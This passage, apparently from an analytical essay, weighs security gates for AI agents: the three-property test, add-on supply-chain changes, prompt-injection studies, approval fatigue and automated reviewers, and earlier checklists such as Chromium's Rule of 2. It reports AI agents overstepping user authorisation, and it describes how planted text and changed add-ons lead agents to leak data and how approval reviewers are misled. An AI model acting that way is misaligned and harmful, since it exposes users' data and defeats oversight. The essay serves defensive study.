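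In a broader count, PromptArmor found that 52.1% of 1,046,413 add-ons used an outside package or web address. This includes add-ons that only exchange data with another service, which helps explain why the share is so much higher. Both counts measure how many add-ons depend on something that another party may be able to change, not how many are malicious.

Criminals already exploit later changes. In August 2026 TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* described a campaign in which attackers copied existing add-ons and later added code to steal credentials. One family of these add-ons had 1.7 million downloads. The hosting platforms removed the listings within twelve hours of learning about the campaign, according to Li and colleagues, but copies remained on other sites and on the computers of people who had installed them. Withdrawing approval from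 an add-on therefore does not remove it from the agents that already use it.

### What an approval covers

Li and colleagues explain that an installed add-on can keep its approval after it changes because the approval attaches to the add-on's identity, not to a particular version of its contents. If its author, or an attacker who has taken over the author's account, publishes a new version, that version inherits the approval. Trusted senders pose the same problem, but the agent gives much more authority to an add-on's instructions than to an ordinary email.

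The approval also lets the add-on direct the agent to do anything the agent can do, although the person installing the add-on reads its description and thinks they are approving only the actions declared there. Isolation can limit what the agent can do, but the format does not require it.

Declarations are a weak basis for a gate for two further reasons. First, software may not enforce them. Li and colleagues found that Claude Code takes an add-on's list of permitted tools into account when it authorises an action, while Anthropic's toolkit for building other agents ignores the list. A reviewer who checks an add-on in one product could therefore reach a conclusion that is wrong for the other. Second, declarations are often inaccurate. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, compared add-ons' declared behaviour with their actual behaviour and found that most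 didn't match. Sloppy documentation explained the vast majority of the gaps, but a small share of the add-ons combined harmless-looking capabilities into attacks such as credential theft.

Meta suggests that tools should declare which of the three properties they involve. These labels would save reviewers time, but a gate that relied on them would be affected by tool authors' mistakes and any differences in enforcement.

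If a gate is applied only once, its approval can therefore become invalid when the owner adds a tool, an outside page changes, a domain expires or a stranger takes over an add-on. Without a deliberate check, the owner would notice only the added tool.

### Whether these errors can be fixed

A supporter of the hard stop can reply that reviewers made these errors in applying the test, and that the test gives the right answer when applied strictly. Under Willison's broad definitions, Agentforce, both Cowork products and Claude with its web-fetch tool all had an outbound channel when the researchers attacked them.

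The reply also applies to Air Security's add-on. A scanner checks for malicious content, and there was none on the day of the scan. The three-property test covers whether an attacker could control what the agent reads, which was possible from the beginning, whatever the outside page said at the time. A reviewer who noticed the link and did not control the page behind it could have recorded untrusted input without predicting the attack. Some automated checks now support this judgment. A scan report on skills.sh, an add-on marketplace, gives a medium-severity warning when an add-on reads outside content that could influence the agent. That warning is useful to a reviewer only if the organisation counts it as a "yes" for untrusted input when applying its gate.

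Defenders of these checklists have proposed several ways to reduce the errors. One is default refusal, in which reviewers treat a property as present until someone shows it is absent. An unexplained web request then counts as an outbound channel, and an add-on from an unknown author counts as untrusted input. This puts the burden of proof on the person who wants to deploy the agent, who usually knows more about it than the reviewer does.

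Closer inspection also helps. *Authoring Agent Skills* (2026) advises organisations to treat an add-on as a software dependency. Before using it, they should read its instructions, scripts, references and outside addresses, and compare each with the add-on's stated purpose. A clean scan cannot replace this work. Palo Alto Networks' *Troubleshoot AI Skill Security Scans* explains that a scan without findings means only that the add-on triggered none of the enabled rules.

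The Hacker News recommends that organisations first find the add-ons they already use, many of which nobody reviewed. They should then obtain new ones through a single source they control, and check them again when anything changes. It also advises pinning each add-on to one version so that an update cannot arrive unnoticed. Li and colleagues propose a stricter rule that ties each approval to a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the add-on's files. Any change to the files would change the code and cancel the approval. Because constant re-approval would be tiresome, they suggest asking for approval again only when a change passes some threshold. Someone would have to set that threshold, and a small edit can have a large effect.

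Neither pinning nor a hash covers material outside the package. The hash of Air Security's add-on would have stayed the same throughout the demonstration. An organisation would have to keep its own copy of the outside documentation, block the agent from fetching the original, or accept that the agent has untrusted input. Pinning can also fail. AIR's *Plugin4Shell*, published in September 2026, reports a flaw that let an attacker replace a trusted plugin in four major coding agents even though the agents had pinned its version. Marketplaces could not fix the flaw, so users had to update the agents.

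These remedies reduce misses but don't eliminate them. Claude Cowork already refused connections by default, and the error was in one of the exceptions. Each entry on an allowlist requires a separate judgment about who can read data at that destination, and someone has to make that judgment again when the destination changes, so a short list is easier to check than a long one.

A reviewer's "no" has some unknown chance of being wrong, and an attacker can search for those mistakes just as they can search for a filter's. This weakens the hard-stop side's objection to filters. But unlike a filter, a corrected restriction does not depend on the attacker's wording. For example, Anthropic stopped its web-fetch tool from following links in fetched pages, and that route will stay closed unless someone reopens it.

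Default refusal can also block many useful agents that no attacker could exploit. If reviewers treat every forwarded email as untrusted, every memory as private and every image as an outbound channel, a large share of useful agents will count as having all three properties.

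## How many agents the test would stop, and how often rightly

A three-property test would stop nearly all the agents that companies can buy today. In *AI Risk Quadrant for Agent Security*, Neelou, Malenkovich and Polyakov (2026) scored 100 products in ten classes, including coding agents, browser agents and office assistants. They found all three properties in 98. The exceptions were one general assistant and one data engineering agent.

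The scoring rules in Adversa AI's *AIRQ Introduction* define the three properties much as Willison does. The assessors, who work with a security vendor, judged each product on its documented default configuration. They chose products for market relevance, not at random. The share may be lower among agents that a company builds for one internal task, or after an administrator switches features off.

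A gate that stops 98 of 100 agents hardly separates risky agents from safe ones. If 50 of the 100 were exploitable, between 49% and 51% of the stops would be correct, about the same as stopping agents at random. Neelou and his co-authors use the combination to set a minimum score for a product's exposure to attack, not to stop deployment. For procurement, they recommend a different gate, which is documented and tested sandboxing.

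### Single tools and whole agents

*Parasites in the Toolchain* (Zhao, Hou and colleagues, September 2025), a survey of tool servers, found almost the opposite. It covered 1,360 MCP servers offering 12,230 tools. A language model read the tools' descriptions, three reviewers checked its answers, and 5,666 tools appeared to have at least one of the three properties. The researchers then ran these tools in a working agent and confirmed 1,062 of them.

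| Property confirmed | Servers | Share of 1,360 |
|---|---|---|
| Brings in untrusted content | 128 | 9.4% |
| Reads private data | 155 | 11.4% |
| Sends data out | 96 | 7.1% |
| All three | 2 | 0.1% |

A reviewer who tested each server separately would stop two of them, but agents use several servers at once. On these counts, an agent with five servers picked at random would have about a 5% chance of having all three properties, rising to about 21% with ten servers and 60% with twenty. Real agents get all three with fewer servers, because people choose tools that complement each other and most commercial agents already come with web and file access.

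The counts are probably too low. About 30% of the servers needed accounts that the researchers could not obtain, and others needed complex software or did not run reliably. An unconfirmed tool is therefore not necessarily a false alarm.

Meta's version of the test probably stops more agents each year, because its third property also covers changing state. *A Formal Security Framework for MCP-Based AI Agents* (2026) cites a study by Stein of 177,436 tools, in which the share of tools that change something outside the conversation rose from 27% to 65% between November 2024 and February 2026.

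### Pairs of add-ons

*When Safe Skills Collide* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed measurement of a combination rule. Its scanner, SkillReact, checked 1,520 of the 5,128 add-ons listed on the public registry ClawHub. Many downloads failed, so the sample may not be representative.

The scanner searches an add-on's code and instructions for wording that suggests any of eight capabilities:

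- reading files
- writing files
- outbound network access
- inbound network access
- reading environment variables
- starting other programs
- using credentials
- collecting information about the system

The researchers forbade ten combinations of capabilities. They applied this rule to single add-ons and then to the combined capabilities of pairs, because Spera had shown that parts that are safe alone can be unsafe together.

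Of the 1,520 add-ons, 869 (57.2%) failed when tested on their own. The remaining 651 form 211,575 pairs, of which the scanner flagged 47,075 (22.25%). If pairs with at least one add-on that had already failed are included, 14% of all possible pairs would pass. An agent with five add-ons contains ten pairs and passes only if all ten pass.

The high rate comes mainly from two common capabilities. The scanner found outbound network access in 70.5% of the add-ons and file reading in 45.6%. Nearly three quarters of the flagged pairs combined the two, as a calendar tool and an expense tracker easily could.

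### The audit of flagged pairs

Wang and colleagues treat 22.25% as a ceiling, and they audited 200 flagged cases, 20 for each forbidden combination, to find out how many of the flags were right. Two language models from different companies assessed each case, and a person then made the final decision. A case counted as a real risk if the add-ons actually had the flagged capabilities and the harm was plausible in some realistic use.

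| Forbidden combination | Flagged pairs | Real risks among 20 audited |
|---|---|---|
| Reading files, outbound access | 33,708 | 2 |
| Reading environment variables, outbound access | 17,808 | 5 |
| Credentials, outbound access | 13,568 | 5 |
| Credentials, reading files, outbound access ("lethal trifecta") | 6,996 | 5 |
| System information, outbound access | 2,968 | 3 |
| Reading environment variables, starting programs | 1,176 | 9 |
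| Writing files, starting programs | 1,022 | 5 |
| Writing files, starting programs, outbound access | 797 | 2 |
| Credentials, starting programs, outbound access | 779 | 2 |
| Inbound access, starting programs | 56 | 1 |

After weighting each combination by how often it occurs, the researchers estimate that 18.2% of the flags were real risks (95% confidence interval 11.3% to 27.4%), so about four in five were false alarms.

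This percentage applies to matches between a pair and a combination. The precision for pairs may differ because one pair can match several combinations. If each pair's matches are either all right or all wrong, about 8,600 pairs are real risks, or 4% of the pairs whose members passed alone.

For the pattern named after the lethal trifecta, 5 of 20 flags were right. With so few cases, the true rate could be from about 9% to 49%. The pattern covers private data and outbound access but, unlike the one Willison described, leaves out untrusted input, which the researchers regard as a feature of the attack and not of an add-on. A test of all three properties would stop fewer pairs, since it would let through those that read nothing from outsiders. Its precision would probably be higher for the same reason, but the study did not measure it.

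Another weakness of the audit is that one person made all the final decisions after seeing both models' verdicts. The models agreed on 159 of the 200 cases, and the auditor accepted their shared verdict every time. The models may have been right in all 159, or their agreement may have influenced the auditor. A second auditor who had not seen the models' verdicts would help to settle this.

### Disagreement about the labels

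Many false alarms start with a wrong label. The scanner matches wording, so it can label an add-on as using credentials even when the description says it needs no API keys. To check how reliable the labels were, Wang and colleagues had a language model relabel 50 of the add-ons and compared the two sets of labels using Cohen's kappa.

Kappa measures how far two raters agree beyond what chance would produce:

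κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of cases on which the raters agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree if each gave the same proportion of "yes" answers but assigned them at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

Suppose both raters answer "yes" for 70% of add-ons. By chance they would agree on 0.7² + 0.3², or 58%. If they actually agree on 80%, over half of that agreement would be expected by chance, and kappa is (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58), or about 0.52.

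Agreement between the scanner and the model was "slight" on a widely used scale, with an average kappa of 0.17 across the eight capabilities. Kappa was highest for outbound network access, at 0.50 ("moderate"), but only 0.20 for using credentials and 0.03 for reading files. In this study, the two therefore disagreed far more about private data than about outbound access. This affects the main result, because the share of flagged pairs falls by 44% if the scanner ignores file reading.

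Kappa does not show which rater was wrong, so the language model may have made some of the errors. People may also do better than a scanner that matches wording. The three reviewers in the survey by Zhao and colleagues reached 0.72 on a version of kappa for more than two raters, and spent an average of 21 seconds per tool. But they were checking a model's answers and could read its reasoning, which may have made them agree more often.

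### Whether a flagged combination can be exploited

The SkillReact audit relied on judgment about which risks were plausible. In a separate experiment, the researchers directly asked models to carry out a harmful action that one of the forbidden combinations makes possible. Claude Haiku 4.5 did so in all nine trials. Claude Opus 4.7 took only the first step in eight of nine trials, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 always refused.

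The researchers then gave six models from other companies the same request and changed only the add-ons described to them. The models complied in 17 of 18 trials with no add-ons, in 12 of 18 with an unrelated pair, and in 11 of 18 with the flagged pair. So the model's disposition mattered more than which add-ons it had.

This is weaker evidence against a configuration gate than it may seem, because the harmful request came from the user, and the gate is meant to protect against text that an attacker plants. A gate also works by removing abilities, but the six models had no working tools in this experiment, so leaving out an add-on removed none.

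A newer study did use planted text. *Detecting Insecure Compositions of Clean Agent Skills via Capability-Flow Graph Analysis* (Li, Fu and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,062 popular add-ons that had passed ClawHub's own security check. The researchers first applied a coarse rule that links any add-on with a risky source of data to any that can take a risky action, which produced 829,462 suspect combinations. They drew 500 of these at random and planted text where the first add-on would read it. They counted an attack as successful if the agent then used the second add-on as the text directed.

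Attacks succeeded in 16.5% of these trials overall, but the rate depended heavily on the software around the model. With the same model and the same 500 combinations, the rate was 40.8% in one agent framework, 7.0% in another and 1.6% in a third. The precision of a combination rule therefore depends on the framework, and a company that measured it on one framework could be wrong by a factor of 25 about another.

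The researchers' own method, a form of flow analysis, also requires that the agent be able to see the first add-on's output and supply the second one's input. This reduced the 829,462 combinations to 13, each of which was exploitable in at least one framework. On a larger set of 13,598 add-ons, the method found 612 combinations, and attacks on them succeeded in 85.6% of trials with the same model.

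Zhao and colleagues tested agents that had all three of Willison's properties. They built ten combinations from popular tool servers and let the agent run without asking for approval. Nine of the ten leaked private data at least once in ten attempts, and 36 of the 100 attempts succeeded. The combination that never leaked consisted of unrelated tools, including one that could only create folders in a music collection.

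By that measure, the three-property test was right about nine agents in ten. But when the researchers tried one of the combinations on seven models, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted every attack, while most attacks succeeded against DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Stopping the same configuration is therefore correct with one model and arguably a false alarm with another. Willison would not call it a false alarm, because a model that has resisted 75 attempts may fail on a better one. The test's precision depends on whether "exploitable" refers to the attacks testers have tried or to any attack someone might find.

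### The miss rate that nobody has measured

None of these studies gives a miss rate for a three-property test. SkillReact's auditor looked only at flagged cases, so the study can estimate precision but not how many real risks the scanner missed. Wang and colleagues say the scanner has very high recall, meaning it misses few real risks, but the audit contains no evidence for this.

The scanner passed 164,500 pairs, so even a low rate of error among them would mean many missed risks. If 1% of those pairs were real risks, the scanner would have missed 1,645 risks and caught roughly 8,600, a miss rate of 16%. If 5% were, it would have missed about half of all the real risks. An auditor who checked 300 of the passed pairs and found no real risks could conclude only, by the rule of three, that probably fewer than 1% of the passed pairs were real risks.

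SkillReact's rules describe only ten combinations in pairs of add-ons, so it may also miss risks from other combinations, including any that need three add-ons to complete.

More precise methods can have the same problem. When Li, Fu and their co-authors dropped the condition that the agent can see the first add-on's output, their method found 126 combinations instead of 13. Attacks on these succeeded 40% of the time on average, which suggests that a typical framework has about 50 exploitable combinations, of which the stricter version had found at most 13. A company that used the stricter version as a gate would have few false alarms but would approve many exploitable agents.

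Counting the cases a test misses requires a list of known cases. In *Unsafe by Flow*, Hou, Zhao and Wang (2026) collected 32 confirmed vulnerabilities in MCP servers, all ordinary software flaws, and ran five scanners on them. Their own scanner found 30, while the other four found between 1 and 11. Since the list came mainly from public advisories, it provides little information about flaws that nobody has discovered yet.

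A scanner's miss rate also depends on what it scans. *Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities* (2026) describes a tool that looks for risky capabilities in a server's code. The tool detected them in all 491 samples of one benchmark. In another collection, it found both of the vulnerable servers written in Python but none of the seven written in JavaScript, which it could not analyse properly. Running the servers and watching their behaviour revealed all seven.

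Nobody appears to have assembled a comparable list for the three-property test. Willison's collection of incidents cannot serve as one, because he chose cases that fit the trifecta. Such a list would have to include every kind of successful attack on an agent, whatever properties the agent had, and record how a reviewer would have answered the test before the attack.

### What people do when a gate stops most agents

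The owner of a stopped agent can remove one of the properties and apply again, which supporters of the test would count as a success. But no published figures show how often owners do this, or how much less useful their agents become. The owner can also ask for an exemption, describe the agent differently, or deploy it without approval.

Neelou and his co-authors observe that coding agents and agents that operate a computer, the two classes with the widest exposure and the weakest defences, typically bypass procurement. Neelou explained in Help Net Security's *Only 11% of production agents pass the AI agent security bar* (2026) that staff adopt these self-serve products themselves, while the products that management buys go through a compliance review. If this pattern holds, a strict gate in procurement would apply mainly to the better-defended agents.

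That does not show that strict gates cause the problem, since people may choose self-serve products just for convenience. DTEX (2026), a security company, warns that trying to block agents will fail in most enterprises and may push their use "further into the shadows", but this is a vendor's prediction, not a measurement. The closest documented case is the software company Gusto, where engineers were bypassing permission checks because of constant approval requests. However, those requests interrupted people at work, whereas a gate refuses a deployment once.

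Relabelling is harder to observe. The person who wants to deploy an agent usually supplies the answers, and a single "no" is enough to pass. If the definitions are vague, that person can get a "no" without lying, by describing a shared mailbox as internal or leaving out a web request that only loads images. A reviewer often can't check such answers against public information. Neelou and his co-authors found public evidence for only 17% of the defences they credited to the 100 products. Nobody appears to have measured how often owners change their answers after a refusal.

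Nobody has measured exemptions either, although a gate with a very high stop rate can hardly work without them. Each exemption that never expires weakens the gate a little more. Adversa AI's scoring rules account for this at the level of individual actions, giving a product at most one point out of three for its approval system if users can permanently exempt a type of command by choosing "always allow".

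Meta's rule still allows an agent with all three properties to run under supervision. If 98 of 100 agents have all three, supervision becomes the normal way to deploy an agent, and protection depends mostly on the people who approve its actions.

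## Whether human approval can cover the exceptions

Meta's rule does not specify how carefully a supervisor must check an agent that has all three properties. Meta prefers human approval and ordinary software guardrails for now, but acknowledges that a user may end up "blindly confirming" a warning. Approval then protects the agent only from the attacks that the user refuses. If people refuse one dangerous request in seven, an attacker needs about 1.2 requests on average to get one approved. The average rises to ten if people refuse nine in ten, and someone may notice the failed attempts.

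### The study of 1,053 testers

In its August 2026 article on auto mode, Anthropic reported how often people refuse dangerous commands. It had hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study, not on their own code. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission request, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving the command did not run it, because only the displayed text had changed.

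Only 143 testers (13.6%) caught the command, while auto mode, the automated reviewer, blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands, including 800 that testers had approved. Adding the testers' review to auto mode would have stopped only 6 more, for a total of 943 (89.6%).

Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. Each tester saw just one dangerous command, so these figures compare different people. The drop may reflect fatigue, or the testers who got through that many requests may have been quicker to approve from the start.

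### How far the result extends

Anthropic sells Claude Code and used the result to justify letting the tool run longer without interruption, so it had an interest in showing that people check badly. Its article does not give the testers' pay, their exact instructions, or the number of harmless requests that they and auto mode refused. Without that last number, the 89% is hard to judge, because a reviewer that blocks everything would catch every dangerous command. In an earlier test on 10,000 actions from its own employees' sessions, Anthropic found that auto mode wrongly blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones, which suggests that it does not block indiscriminately.

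The setting could have biased the human result in either direction. The testers may have been careless because they had nothing of their own to lose, or more careful than usual because they knew that someone was judging their work.

Assessing a command also takes technical knowledge. Most people can understand a request to pay a stranger or email a list of customers, so they may refuse those more often. But the commands behind the 13.6% figure were clearly dangerous, and an attacker who controls an agent would try to make the request look routine. The figure is therefore a poor estimate of how often people would refuse a harmful message or payment.

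Anthropic's data from real use are consistent with the experiment but are weaker evidence. Among sessions from May and June 2026 that the company's safety pipeline had flagged, a model found serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested in 6.3% of manually approved sessions and 2.4% of auto mode sessions. Users had chosen their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work.

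Willison accepted that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but pointed out that 11% of the dangerous commands would still have got through.

### Signs of fatigue in other studies

Independent researchers have also found signs of fatigue. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) analysed 11,429 reviews by 400 people who repeatedly checked code that AI agents had submitted to public software projects. The reviewers approved 27.9% of submissions in the first tenth of their reviews and 42.4% in the last tenth, while their comments per review fell by 22%. Their approval of code written by people fell over the same period, so they were not becoming more lenient in general. However, the agents' code may have improved, and Yu and colleagues did not measure its quality directly.

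In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. In the survey, 33.6% said they had become less careful about permission requests over time, and 20.6% said they approve by default. A reviewer's confidence is also a weak safeguard. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a controlled study of 36 people doing programming tasks with an agent, participants were often highly confident while missing defects that produced no visible failure.

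Many users avoid approval requests altogether. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks off, and 62% of users have either used that mode or told the agent to stop asking about commands. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reported that new users automatically approve everything in about 20% of sessions, and that people grant more autonomy as they gain experience.

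*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and users' files and found that weak user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, including some of those 80, the approval request did not show what the command would do to the files.

### Asking less often

Supporters of supervision can reply that these people faced too many requests. If an agent asked only before it sent something out or did something irreversible, each request would be unusual and might get more attention. Meta's hypothetical travel assistant works this way, asking only about bookings and payments. OpenAI also reserves approval for exceptions in its own use of Codex. Its network policy, described in *Running Codex safely*, allows expected destinations, blocks unwanted ones and requires approval for unfamiliar ones.

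Running agents in a sandbox can remove most approval requests. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustration from OpenAI's internal use of Codex. Of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and ran without approval, and the other 720 would have interrupted the user.

The timing of approval also matters. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) found that most agent systems asked for confirmation only at the end of a task. Confirmation at that point is fine for a draft but too late for an email the agent has already sent.

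Some evidence suggests that people pay more attention to unusual requests. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 76.6% of respondents said they check requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges more carefully, and 63.6% said the same of unexpected requests. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents but only 3% of its permission requests. Both findings are weak evidence, because the survey answers describe what people believe they do, and a user may reject a plan because it is a poor solution, not because it is dangerous. In the study of 1,053 testers, even those who saw the dangerous command early in a session caught it only about 17% of the time.

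Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested the argument more directly, with 113 people who did not work in software. They supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for. These included reading private messages, buying a $25 airport lounge pass and announcing publicly that the user was travelling. Participants worked under one of three designs:

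- In one group, people decided on all 18 actions and refused 59.6% of the 7 that went too far.
- In another, a model let 8 actions through and asked people about the other 10, including all 7 that went too far. They refused 53.9% of those.
- The remaining group set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 81% of the rules, and when the agent then asked about an action that went too far, they refused only 33.2% of the time.

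The gap between 59.6% and 53.9% could easily be due to chance. But reducing the requests from 18 to 10 did not make people stricter, even though they should have refused most of the remaining ones. The 33.2% is harder to compare because it excludes actions that people had already allowed or forbidden by rule.

An 18-action session is too short to show what happens over weeks, and no real money or data was at stake. Some approvals were also harmless. In the group that decided on every action, 88% let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight. Excluding that action raises the group's refusal rate to 68%, but the group still approved about one in three of the other unrequested actions.

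### Showing what an action would do

People also need enough information to make a good decision. Wang and colleagues' survey of agent systems found that most approval requests in commercial products show a raw command on a single line. Even full details of the next action may not reveal the problem. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. A planted note causes the agent to copy the underlying invoice rows into the report, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The recipient and file name are correct, so only the file's history shows that something is wrong.

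One study compared four designs for presenting approval requests to 80 unpaid volunteers. Each volunteer used one design and judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe.

| What the volunteer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
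| The details, the user's original instruction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same information, organised to show the action's consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Better information more than halved the number of unsafe approvals, but volunteers using the best design still approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests. The difference between the last two designs could be due to chance. Each decision with the best design took 33 seconds, so 100 requests would take 55 minutes. This design is therefore practical only if the agent rarely asks for approval.

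These results probably overstate how often people would catch unsafe requests in everyday use. Half of the requests were unsafe, so the volunteers had good reason to be suspicious. Anthropic's testers, who encountered one dangerous request in a whole session, caught 13.6% of such requests, while volunteers who saw only a short description refused 45% of the unsafe ones. The people and tasks differed too, so the rarity of dangerous requests may explain only part of the gap.

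### Letting software approve

An automated reviewer does not get tired, but it still makes mistakes. Before the August study, Anthropic tested auto mode on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user authorised. Auto mode missed 17% of them, though with so few cases the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. Anthropic said auto mode was arguably a step backwards for anyone already checking every action carefully.

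The miss rate can be far higher on ambiguous work. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, gave Claude Code 128 tasks in which the user's goal was clear but its limits were not, such as a request to cancel old computing jobs when some belonged to the user's colleagues. Auto mode let through 81.0% of the unsafe actions, partly because the classifier does not review edits to files inside the project, which the agent sometimes used to get the same result as a command. Of the actions it did review, the classifier let through 70.3% of the unsafe ones and blocked 31.9% of the safe ones. Ji and colleagues deliberately chose difficult cases and warn against comparing their results with Anthropic's 17%. They also tested an April version, which Anthropic has since strengthened.

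Of the 720 actions in the Codex example, OpenAI's equivalent, Auto-review, approved 713 and denied 7. The agent found a safer alternative for 4 of the denied actions, and only 3 came back to the user. In tests with artificial cases, Auto-review denied 90.3% of actions that went beyond the user's wishes and 99.3% of those caused by prompt injection. But Trębacz and colleagues warn that it does not guarantee security, because testers found ways to mislead it. Automated review may improve if it considers what a command does instead of how it is written. In *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a system that did this had a harmful-outcome rate of 6.7%, compared with at least 14.8% for six existing systems.

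With automated review, the user in OpenAI's example would have three requests to consider instead of 720, and could spend several minutes on each. But that user would never see the dangerous actions that the software wrongly approves, so they could not correct those mistakes, however carefully they checked the three requests. Meta's rule would allow a reliable automated reviewer in place of a person, but it does not specify an acceptable miss rate. A company worried about a persistent attacker would find a miss rate of 11% hard to defend.

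### Deciding in advance

Some agents run in the background, when nobody is available to approve anything. For example, Claude Code in auto mode stops the process after repeated refusals if no user is present.

An organisation can instead forbid certain actions in advance. In Yan's experiment, both requests to read private data went beyond the task, so a rule of "never" would have blocked them without hindering the work. Only 10 of the 35 people who set rules chose "never", while 23 chose "ask". When the agent later asked those 23, 15 let it read their bank transactions and 17 let it read their private messages. Choosing "ask" postpones the decision until the agent makes its request, when people often say yes. A rule of "never" restricts what the agent can reach, as the three-property test does, and does not depend on anyone's attention.

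## What checklists have achieved elsewhere in security

Fixed rules like these predate AI agents. Developers of Google's Chrome browser have followed one since 2019, the UK has certified organisations against five basic controls since 2014, and card companies impose a security standard on every business that handles card data. Researchers have measured how well some of these gates work.

### Chromium's Rule of 2

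The closest precedent is the rule that Meta credited when it published its own. Chromium is the open-source project on which Google builds Chrome. Chromium's *The Rule Of 2* tells developers to pick no more than two of three properties when they write code:

- untrustworthy inputs, such as anything that arrives from the internet
- an unsafe implementation language, chiefly C or C++, in which a programming mistake can let an attacker corrupt the program's memory
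- high privilege, which means that the code runs with wide access to the user's computer

A bug typically causes a flaw of high or critical severity when the code handles untrusted input, is written in an unsafe language, and runs with high privilege. Developers can lower the privilege by running the code in a sandbox, write it in a safer language, or accept input only from a source they have good reason to trust. Willison (2025), in *Chromium Docs*, noted the similarity to his lethal trifecta.

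Chrome's security team enforces the rule. Chromium's *Rule of 2*, an older version of the same page, says the team "will generally not approve" a code change or new feature with all three properties, such as new C++ code that reads untrustworthy data in the browser's main process.

In practice, developers often have less choice than the rule suggests. LeadDev's *What Your Browser Can Teach You* (2024), a conference talk, points out that the browser's existing code is in C++, so developers cannot avoid the unsafe language. They must therefore keep untrustworthy input away from high privilege. Similarly, an email assistant cannot work without private data, so its designer can only restrict the other two properties.

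Chrome's reviewers can establish the three properties more easily than an agent's reviewers. The programming language is obvious from the code. Privilege depends on which process runs the code, and the operating system enforces each process's limits. Deciding whether input is trustworthy takes more judgement, but Chromium describes handling untrustworthy input as "almost everything we do in a web browser", so a reviewer who assumes the input is untrustworthy will seldom be wrong.

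Some judgement is still needed, because the danger depends on what the code does with the input. Turning a stream of bytes into a web page is error-prone, and an attacker can exploit the choices the code makes along the way. A function that performs the same arithmetic on any input, such as a checksum, is less risky. These judgements are still less uncertain than deciding whether a customer database contains text from strangers. Chromium's reviewers also see each code change before it enters the browser, whereas an agent's add-ons can change after approval.

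Chrome's developers also give up less by complying. Nobody wants an unsafe language for its own sake, so a developer can rewrite a component in a safer one without losing any of the component's functions. According to the LeadDev talk, fast, parallel code is also hard to write in C++, so a rewrite may improve speed as well as security. All three of an agent's properties are useful, and removing any of them usually makes the agent less capable. Chrome's security team can therefore refuse a change without depriving users of a feature, while a company that refuses an agent often gives up something useful.

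### Five controls for ordinary attacks

Cyber Essentials is a UK government certificate for organisations that have five basic protections:

- firewalls, which control what can connect to a network
- secure configuration, such as replacing default passwords
- user access control, which limits each person to the systems they need
- protection against malicious software
- prompt installation of security updates

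For the basic Cyber Essentials certificate, an organisation assesses itself and an outside body verifies the answers. Cyber Essentials Plus adds independent testing. Organisations must renew either certificate every year, and some government suppliers must have one.

The designers kept the list short. In *Cyber Essentials*, a 2025 brochure from the National Cyber Security Centre, deputy director Chris Ensor explains that government specialists had investigated attacks on several large organisations. The attackers were capable but did not use advanced techniques, and each attack would have been stopped by at least one of the five controls. Industry suggested many more controls. The designers considered whether each would make a real difference against an attacker using publicly known tools over the internet, knowing that every addition would make certification harder and more expensive.

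Organisations certified to a broader standard can still lack some of the basics. The *Cyber Essentials impact evaluation* (2024), commissioned by the UK's technology ministry, DSIT, surveyed 53 organisations that had a certificate for ISO 27001, a much broader security standard, but not for Cyber Essentials. Of these, 42% said they met only some of the requirements for Cyber Essentials' five controls.

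### The two Lancaster figures

Researchers at Lancaster University carried out the first systematic test of the five controls, with government funding. In *Cyber Security Controls Effectiveness* (Such, Vidler and colleagues, 2015), they drew 200 known flaws at random from public lists for 2013 and 2014. They then judged on paper whether the controls would protect a company from a remote attacker who exploited each flaw with readily available tools. They also studied the networks of four small companies to see which flaws would affect them. *Basic Cyber Hygiene* (Such, Ciholas and colleagues, 2019) reports the results for those companies.

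| Flaws considered | Total | Fully mitigated | Partially mitigated | Not mitigated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole sample | 200 | 131 (65.5%) | 61 (30.5%) | 8 (4%) |
| Flaws affecting at least one of the four companies | 137 | 95 (69.3%) | 40 (29.2%) | 2 (1.5%) |

People also cite a much higher figure from the summary of the 2015 report, that the controls mitigated more than 99% of the flaws in the four companies studied. This figure leaves out flaws that affected none of the companies and counts partial mitigation as mitigation.

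Even on that basis, the table gives only 135 of 137, or 98.5%. The remaining difference probably comes from counting a flaw once for each company it affected. The four companies had 119, 79, 116 and 103 applicable flaws, or 417 in all, so the figure would exceed 99% if at most four of those were unmitigated.

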